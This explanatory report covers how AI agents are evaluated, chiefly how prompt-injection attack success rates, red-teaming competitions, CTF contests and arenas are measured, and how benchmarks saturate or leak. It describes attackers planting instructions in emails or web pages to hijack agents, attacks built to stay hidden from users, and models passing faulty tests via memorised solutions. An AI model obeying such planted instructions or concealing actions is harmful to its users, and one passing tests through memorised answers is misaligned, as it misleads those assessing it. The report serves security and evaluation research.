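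Sellers can run a small trial to measure the most important number, the share of real buyers who accept the higher price. Suppose 95% of real buyers accept 80, for an expected profit of 19 per buyer, and each sale at 90 earns a profit of 30. Asking 90 is then more profitable only if more than 63% of buyers accept it (19/30). If 50 of 100 real buyers accepted 90, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 60%, which is below 63%, so the seller could safely choose 80.

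## Tests in which one agent attacks and another defends

A seller can lose a few sales and still make a good profit. An agent that manages someone's email and bank account has less room for error, because even if it resists 99 attacks, it could send the user's files to a stranger on the hundredth. A security test therefore needs to measure how often attacks succeed and what happens when the attacker keeps trying.

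### One attempt and many attempts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attacker makes the defending agent break a rule. Most such tests use prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into an email, web page or other material that the agent will read, hoping it will obey them instead of its user. The rate depends on the defender d, the attacker a and the number of attempts k:

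ASR(d, a, k) = the average, over all scenarios, of the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

This is pass@k from the attacker's side. If all attempts are independent and have the same chance p of success, the rate is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

Repeated attacks usually gain less than this formula predicts because scenarios, like benchmark tasks, differ in difficulty.

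Three published comparisons show the size of this effect. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes rates for one and 15 attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test that tried attacks with five goals 25 times each. VentureBeat reports a test of up to 200 attempts on an agent that operates a graphical interface.

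| Defending model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% (15 attempts) | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% (25 attempts) | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | almost 100% |

A single-attempt rate understates the danger from a persistent attacker and the formula overstates it, so testers have to measure repeated attempts directly. Defenders also differ widely. In the first two rows, one attempt against Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. That comparison appears to come from Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, so an independent test would be useful.

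An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. If 100,000 agents read the same malicious email and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 200 users suffer.

### What a fixed set of attacks can show

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, is a widely used fixed suite. It simulates settings for office work, messaging, travel and banking, and pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal there. Banking, for example, has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which make 144 test cases. The original suite had 97 user tasks and 629 test cases across the four settings.

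*SecOPD* (2026) reports that version 1.2.1 has 949 cases. All the growth came from office work, which rose from 240 cases (38% of the suite) to 560 (59%). Overall rates from the first and current versions are therefore not comparable, even if the attack text is the same.

*AgentDojo* reports three figures: how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attack achieves its goal (the attack success rate). The first two are necessary because an agent that refuses to do anything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. Programs check the results by inspecting the simulated accounts and mailboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

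In their 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. This may be partly because

attack success rate = chance that the agent obeys × chance that it then succeeds.

If an agent obeys 40% of attacks and successfully carries out 90% of those, the attack success rate is 36%. A less capable agent that obeys 60% but carries out only half of those has a rate of 30%. The second agent looks safer by this measure, but it could become the more dangerous one once its developer improves its skills.

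More recent results on *AgentDojo* show that a ranking can depend heavily on the choice of attacks. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models twice, putting the same attack text in a different part of the agent's input each time. The success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.8% to 74.6%, while the rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. The order reversed for 35 of the 78 pairs of models. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs, so a model's rank in one test was of very little use in predicting its rank in the other.

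A fixed set is still useful for regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to check whether anything got worse. If the same 949 attacks succeed 6% of the time after an update, up from 2%, the developer has good reason to hold the update back. A fixed set also lets buyers compare agents under identical conditions.

But it limits the worst case only from below:

worst case for d = the highest ASR(d, a, k) over all possible attackers ≥ the highest rate in the test.

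A real attacker can study the defence and look for attacks that a fixed test set doesn't include. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tried this against a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest one they developed for that model succeeded in 81%. They developed the attacks on one group of user tasks and measured the rate on another, so the increase was not due to tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a defence that blocked every attack in a fixed set failed against 28% of adapted ones, although another defence held up. The higher rates are still lower bounds, since a better attacker might succeed more often.

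### Red-teaming competitions

In red teaming, people look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. The company Gray Swan has run two large public red-teaming competitions for agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which ran for a month in spring 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in which an attack usually counted only if it also stayed hidden from the user.

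| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |

In both competitions, participants successfully attacked every model at least once. The models, scenarios and rules for success all differed between the two, so the similar rates in the last row don't show that security stayed the same.

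An attack success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated per attempt or per scenario. In the second competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, or 35%. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, in 8.5% of attempts, and participants broke it at least once in all 37 scenarios.

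If the attempts on Opus 4.5 had been spread evenly, with about 324 per scenario, and each had a 0.5% chance of success, participants should have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 35%. Either the model was weaker in certain scenarios or the attackers concentrated their effort on certain scenarios. Participants could choose where to spend their time, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

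Counting successful attacks can also exaggerate the number of separate weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times.

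Neither competition found a clear link between capability and security. The first showed little consistent relation. In the second, more capable models were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark. But with only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, which is compatible with a strong link or none, so it is too early to conclude that capability makes no difference. A high capability score doesn't guarantee security, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

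Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually know less. But the rates are not a true maximum, since more skilled participants with more time could have done better.

A competition can also supply a fixed benchmark. The organisers of the first competition selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. One attack per scenario broke 20–60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke nearly all of them for most models. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because the set leaves out failed attempts. Such a set becomes less informative as new models and defences appear, which is one reason to repeat the competition. Gray Swan relaunched its contest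 in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Fresh tasks without an opponent

Hacking contests often use a format called capture the flag (CTF), in which each problem hides a secret text, the flag, that proves a team has solved it. Several fixed benchmarks reuse old CTF problems. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested whether agents do equally well on previously unpublished problems.

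GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each ran in two scaffolds, making six agents. The agents entered five live contests in 2025 and attempted 180 problems from NYU CTF Bench, a fixed set from contests held between 2017 and 2023. Each agent had three attempts per problem, with a limit of about $3 per attempt. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live problems and 14.4% of the fixed ones.

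Leaked solutions are one possible cause of the gap, since many old problems have public solutions that the models may have seen in training. When the researchers added an instruction to one scaffold not to use remembered information about the problems, two models' average solve rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. Those models solved 5.4% of the live problems, so the instruction removed about half of the gap. This suggests that leaks contributed, but the instruction may also have discouraged the agents from using legitimate knowledge, or failed to stop all use of remembered solutions.

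The live problems may also have been harder. Ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks these contests, suggest that the two groups were broadly comparable, but the ratings cover whole contests, not single problems. Lee and colleagues could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of leaked solutions. Contest deadlines could also have lowered the live scores, though the spending limit was the same in both tests. The deadlines prevented the researchers from repeating the live runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error.

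The three models finished in the same order in both tests. This is weak evidence that the fixed set ranks models correctly, because two random orderings of three models would match one time in six.

These models are now old. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported results from the training platform Hack The Box in which teams with AI worked faster, but the best human team solved more problems.

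A live CTF of this kind gives the agent a set of new, fixed tasks. Many teams play at once and the organisers publish a ranking, as in a competitive arena, but the problems don't change in response to the agent and rival teams don't interfere with its work. Because the problems are new, live contests reduce the risk of leaked answers, but they don't test how an agent copes with an opponent that reacts.

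### Finding and repairing flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested defence more directly. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching real open-source software for security flaws and repairing them without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, but the systems could also find existing ones.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain the scoring. An input that proved a flaw was worth up to 2 points and a working repair up to 6. Teams could also earn points by judging bug reports and by correctly linking their findings. For most submissions, the value fell by half between the start of a task and its deadline. Inaccurate submissions reduced the score for the whole task, by 6% if half were correct and by 13% if 40% were. These figures fit a multiplier of

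1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of correct submissions. A few mistakes thus cost almost nothing, but guessing all the time is expensive.

The table shows the top three teams and the sixth.

| Team | Proving flaws | Repairs | Reports and links | Final score | Lost to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 142.2 | 392.8 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 66.1 | 219.4 | 0.6 |
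| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 54.7 | 210.7 | 16.3 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 20.7 | 105.0 | 0.3 |

Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty. Reliability mattered even more than accuracy. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the final, while Team Atlanta's kept running. The sixth-placed team was second-best at proving flaws but had a bug in the software that submitted its repairs. Zhang and colleagues later found that a standard tool for crashing programs with automatically generated inputs could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws under ideal conditions. They conclude that a system could have finished in the top three by reliably applying such basic techniques. The ranking therefore reflects how well each complete system worked more than how good its ideas were.

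DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the average cost per task was about $152. A flaw counts toward these percentages if any team found or repaired it, so a single system would likely find and repair fewer.

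Teams interacted only a little in the contest. The organisers tested each repair against the inputs found by any of the teams, so a rival's discovery could expose a bad repair. But no system attacked another or responded to a rival's moves.

DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge was a true contest of attack and defence, in which systems had to repair their own programs while writing attacks against their opponents' programs. DARPA (2016) called the final the first all-machine hacking tournament, and ForAllSecure's Mayhem won it. These systems predate today's language models. *SWE-Duel* is a recent contest between language-model agents in which one agent hides a bug and another looks for it, though its two sides also take turns instead of reacting to each other continuously.

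### Why weak attackers prove little

A defender's result, like a rating, depends on its opponents. In the second Gray Swan competition, none of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest models to break, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios with other attacks. When the researchers tried the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 against the other models, 44–81% succeeded, depending on the model.

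Running more weak attacks adds only a little evidence that a defense works. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is about 1%. An attacker who succeeds 1% of the time would still have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The limit also applies only to attempts like those tested, and a stronger attacker would make different ones.

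Attackers' failure to break an agent is stronger evidence that it is secure if they would usually break an insecure one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be secure or insecure, and that nobody can break a secure one. If the attackers break 5% of insecure agents, their failure raises the probability that this agent is secure from 50% to about 51%, but if they break 90%, it rises to about 91%.

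Testers can estimate that share by having the same attackers also test agents with known weaknesses. Because the Gray Swan participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, their failure to break Opus 4.5 in 24 of them is evidence that Opus 4.5 is more resistant, at least to attackers with their skill and time.

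## How saturation, leaked tasks and new entrants affect scores

Tests of ability also become less informative as agents improve. Saturation occurs when leading agents score so high that a test no longer separates them. Contamination occurs when test tasks or answers appear in a model's training data or the model can access them during the test. Contamination can raise a score without any gain in skill.

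### Saturation and the Remote Labor Index

We can treat a benchmark task as an opponent in a Bradley–Terry match. The chance that an agent solves it is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d))),

where θ is the agent's ability and d is the difficulty of the task. If all tasks are equally hard, raising θ by one unit can take an agent from 2.5% to 6.5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 97.5% to 99.1%. The same improvement is worth 23 points in the middle of the scale and 1.6 points near the top. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, 1.6 points is fewer than two tasks, which luck can easily hide. Scores near zero separate agents just as badly.

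The Remote Labor Index has moved from the bottom of this curve towards the middle in about a year. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

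| Date | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

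The best score rose by about 1.5 points a month until July and by more than six points a month after that. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from the shape of the curve relating θ to the score. Measured in θ, the pace rose by only half, from about 0.22 to 0.33 a month.

The test conditions changed too. For the July results, the testers used stronger scaffolds and allowed up to 24 hours per project. Each project had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. These changes make sense for finding out what agents can do today, but the rise since October 2025 is therefore not all due to better models.

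Automated judges can also become less accurate as new models appear. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched that of human evaluators. Its pass rates for newer models were far too high, at 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from human evaluators. One reason is that checking this kind of work requires skilled use of professional software. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge still ranked the models nearly as people did, so it can help compare them but can't measure how much work they can do.

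### Why developers left SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is much closer to the top of its scale. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 tasks, chosen from 1,699 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models.

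Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair with a different function name failed. Other tests checked for features that the task descriptions left out.

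If no agent could pass any of these 82 tasks legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. But in June 2026 the website Digital Applied (2026) listed a score of 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is 443 of the 500 tasks. To reach that score, Opus 4.8 must have passed at least 25 of the faulty tasks, even if it solved all 418 others. Some of those 25 may have been very hard rather than impossible, but a model can also pass a faulty test if it has memorized what the test checks for.

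A model can remember the solution to a task because the tasks come from public software projects. Developers train models on public code, which can include the original repair and later release notes describing it. While working on one task, for example, GPT-5.2 recalled that version 4.1 of the web framework Django had introduced a setting called "edit_only". The hidden tests required that setting, though the task description did not specify it. Faulty tests thus increase the advantage from contamination, since a model that does not remember the solution has to guess the missing requirement.

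To look for memorised tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for hints.

The effect on a score depends on how many tasks leaked and how much the leak helps:

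score = (1 − c) × s + c × h,

where c is the share of leaked tasks, s is the model's success rate without a leak, and h its success rate with one. If s is 60%, c is 30% and h is 95%, the model scores 70.5%. OpenAI's test shows that c is above zero for all three models, but it doesn't measure c or h. The company's conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is therefore plausible but not proved.

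OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. SWE-bench Pro became outdated even faster. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A new audit then found faults in 200 tasks using one method and 249 using another, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

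The leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are faulty, which is the lower count, it must have passed at least 56 of them. By the same count, only about 30 tasks have tests that check too little and let an incomplete repair pass. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks with other kinds of fault, perhaps by guessing well or remembering solutions. OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorised solutions in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair.

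### Private tasks and fresh tasks

The most direct remedy for contamination is to keep the tasks secret. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This process is expensive, and secrecy makes errors in the tasks harder to find. Outsiders could check the SWE-bench Pro tasks only because they were public. The tasks are also not fully secret when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every task the model attempts.

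Other organisers replace their tasks regularly, as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do, or use new problems from live contests, as in CTFusion. This leaves less time for answers to leak, but old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. Suppose model A scores 60% on the spring tasks and model B scores 55% on the autumn tasks. B may be worse, or the autumn tasks may be harder. If A scores 45% on the autumn tasks, B is better on those tasks, but organisers can run this check only while A is still available. They can instead carry some old tasks over into the new set, though those are the tasks most likely to have leaked.

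Murphy points out in *Agent Island* that harder tasks create the same difficulty. One response is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks so that people can compare models tested on different ones. In May 2026, Murphy published a proposal to replace the tasks with opponents.

### Survivor for language models

Agent Island is modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk privately in pairs, make a speech to the group, and vote to eliminate one player. The two survivors then make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner, so a player who betrays too many others may reach the final and lose.

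Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and rated them with the Plackett–Luce model, in which a player's chance of winning is its skill divided by the total skill of all seven players. GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. Against six players with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would be expected to win 48% of its games, compared with 14% for a player of equal skill. It won 68 of 152, or 45%. The estimates are rough because each game produces only one winner. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's skill runs from 3.73 to 7.97, but under the Plackett–Luce model the probability that GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.2 is still 99.8%.

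Murphy argues that this design resists saturation because a new model can always beat the current leader. Murphy accepts that the arena could still saturate if models stopped improving at the game, because the leaders would then take turns winning. A new model can always take first place, but the skill ratings are only relative, so a generation of models could become much better at persuasion and get exactly the same ratings as the one before. A fixed benchmark such as the Remote Labor Index can show whether a new generation is better at its tasks.

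Researchers have solved Four in a Row and checkers, meaning they have worked out the result when both sides play perfectly. Checkers ends in a draw, and the first player wins Four in a Row. Two perfect models that took turns moving first would therefore score 50% against each other in both games, and further matches could not separate them. Current models are still some way from this point. In Game Arena's Four in a Row, the top two are 87 rating points apart, which predicts a score of 62% for the leader.

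The second claim is that an arena resists contamination, since a model cannot memorise answers when its opponents adapt. But a model can still learn the game. The rules of Agent Island stay the same, people have written a great deal about *Survivor*, and Murphy has published the logs of all 999 games. A developer could also have a model play thousands of practice games before it enters. The model would learn a real skill, unlike when it memorises a bug repair, but that skill might be of little use outside the game. Murphy's results don't show how much such knowledge helped the leading models.

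The choice of entrants can also favour a developer. In finals between models from different companies, a voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose a finalist from its own company. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and only 3.7 for Anthropic's, which could be chance. The finalists were anonymous, so voters may have liked a style similar to their own. OpenAI had 11 of the 49 models, more than any other company, so this preference may have added to GPT-5.5's lead. The rating formula cannot correct for this preference because it assumes that a player's skill is the same regardless of who the other six players are.

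### Models that write the questions

Another way to keep a test fresh is to have the contestants write it. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu et al., 2026), ten models questioned one another over 3,600 rounds. In each round, the questioner sees how its opponent answered earlier questions and writes a new question, with an answer and a way to check it. The opponent sees the question only if three other models, acting as judges, all accept it. The opponent gains a point for a correct answer. The questioner normally gains a point if the answer is wrong, and loses one if its question is rejected.

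The questions exposed lasting weaknesses. After a model had failed in a subject, it incorrectly answered 18.3% of later questions in that subject from other questioners, compared with 3.6% where it had no earlier failure.

New questions did not prevent saturation, however. GPT-5.5 answered 98.6% of the accepted questions correctly, and five of the ten models scored at least 96%. In a separate run on the humanities and social sciences, all ten averaged 98.3%. One likely reason is that a questioner must solve its own question and convince the judges, so it cannot easily ask questions beyond its own ability.

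Writing questions separated the models better than answering them did. The judges rejected 30.0% of the questions from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 8.1% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of its opponents' questions correctly. Among the rejected questions from Opus 4.6 and its opponents, some had calculations that contradicted the stated answer, and others depended on an unspecified version of a programming language.

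The answer scores are also not fully comparable, because no two models face the same questions. GPT-5.5 was the best questioner, defeating opponents with its questions in 23.1% of rounds. The other nine models each faced those questions in a ninth of their rounds, but GPT-5.5 never had to answer its own, so its answer score of 98.6% is probably slightly inflated. Judging errors may also affect the scores, and Chen and colleagues have not yet had experts check the judges' decisions across the subjects.

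### Why GPT-5.5 lost 27 points

A model's arena rating can change even when the model stays the same. GPT-5.5 ranked first among 23 models in Game Arena's first release, with a rating of 310.6. In the November 2026 release, it ranked fifth among 39 models, with a rating of 283.6. Plomecka and colleagues list it among 15 models whose entries they left unchanged, so a new scaffold did not cause the drop.

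Its drop from first to fifth has a simple explanation, which is that four of the 16 new models rated higher. The loss of 27 points is harder to explain. Because only differences between ratings have meaning, the organisers first had to fix the scale. They did this by anchoring, which means holding the average of a chosen group constant:

new rating of i = raw rating of i + (165.49 − average raw rating of the 15 unchanged models).

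The figure 165.49 is the average rating of those 15 models in the first release. Anchoring to a group is much safer than setting the weakest model to zero, as the first release did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the weakest model then, but it rose by 95 points after the organisers reran it with a new scaffold. GPT-6 Luna is now the weakest, at 77.8. If the organisers had set it to zero, GPT-5.5 would have fallen by 105 points, to 205.8, instead of by 27.

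Anchoring fixes the group's average rating, but individual models' ratings can still change. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 21.5 points and GPT-5.4 mini gained 19.2. Luck in the matches is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's change, because its 95% intervals in the two releases are 12 points apart. The likelier cause is the change in opponents, together with a different mix of close and one-sided matches, which also shifted the leaders' ratings in the simulated re-entries. Plomecka and colleagues do not identify the cause. The unchanged models stayed in nearly the same order, with only two of their 105 pairs switching.

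Changing the scaffold had a much larger effect. When the organisers reran eight of the original models with an updated scaffold, the models' ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 45.6 to 146.9. The new opponents may have contributed, but none of the unchanged models gained as much as 20 points. Game Arena records each rerun as a new entry, so readers don't mistake a better scaffold for a better model. Readers of the Remote Labor Index need the same information about its scaffolds and budgets.

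An anchor group also weakens as its models stop playing. Three of the 15 models, o3, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.20, stopped in October 2026. Their old results still count, but Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 arrived too late to play them, so these newcomers can be compared with those three only through other models.

### Choosing which version to enter

Developers can also influence a leaderboard by deciding what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test many unreleased models privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the results they liked. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the company released Llama 4.

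A developer that tests many versions and picks the best result will, on average, score higher than one that tests a single version, even if all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the chosen version would remove this error. If the versions really differ, the developer also finds the one that voters like best, and new votes would not remove that advantage.

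Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. A company can learn from this data what users ask and which answers they prefer, then train a model to suit them. Liu and colleagues later simulated this behaviour with developers who chase Elo ratings. Arena rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that all developers were welcome to submit more models and that testing more models from one company did not wrong another.

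Fixed benchmarks with public tasks allow the same kind of selection. A developer can run 27 versions on its own computers and announce only the best score, and nobody outside the company can count the attempts. An arena has a record of the attempts made on it and could publish that record next to each rating.
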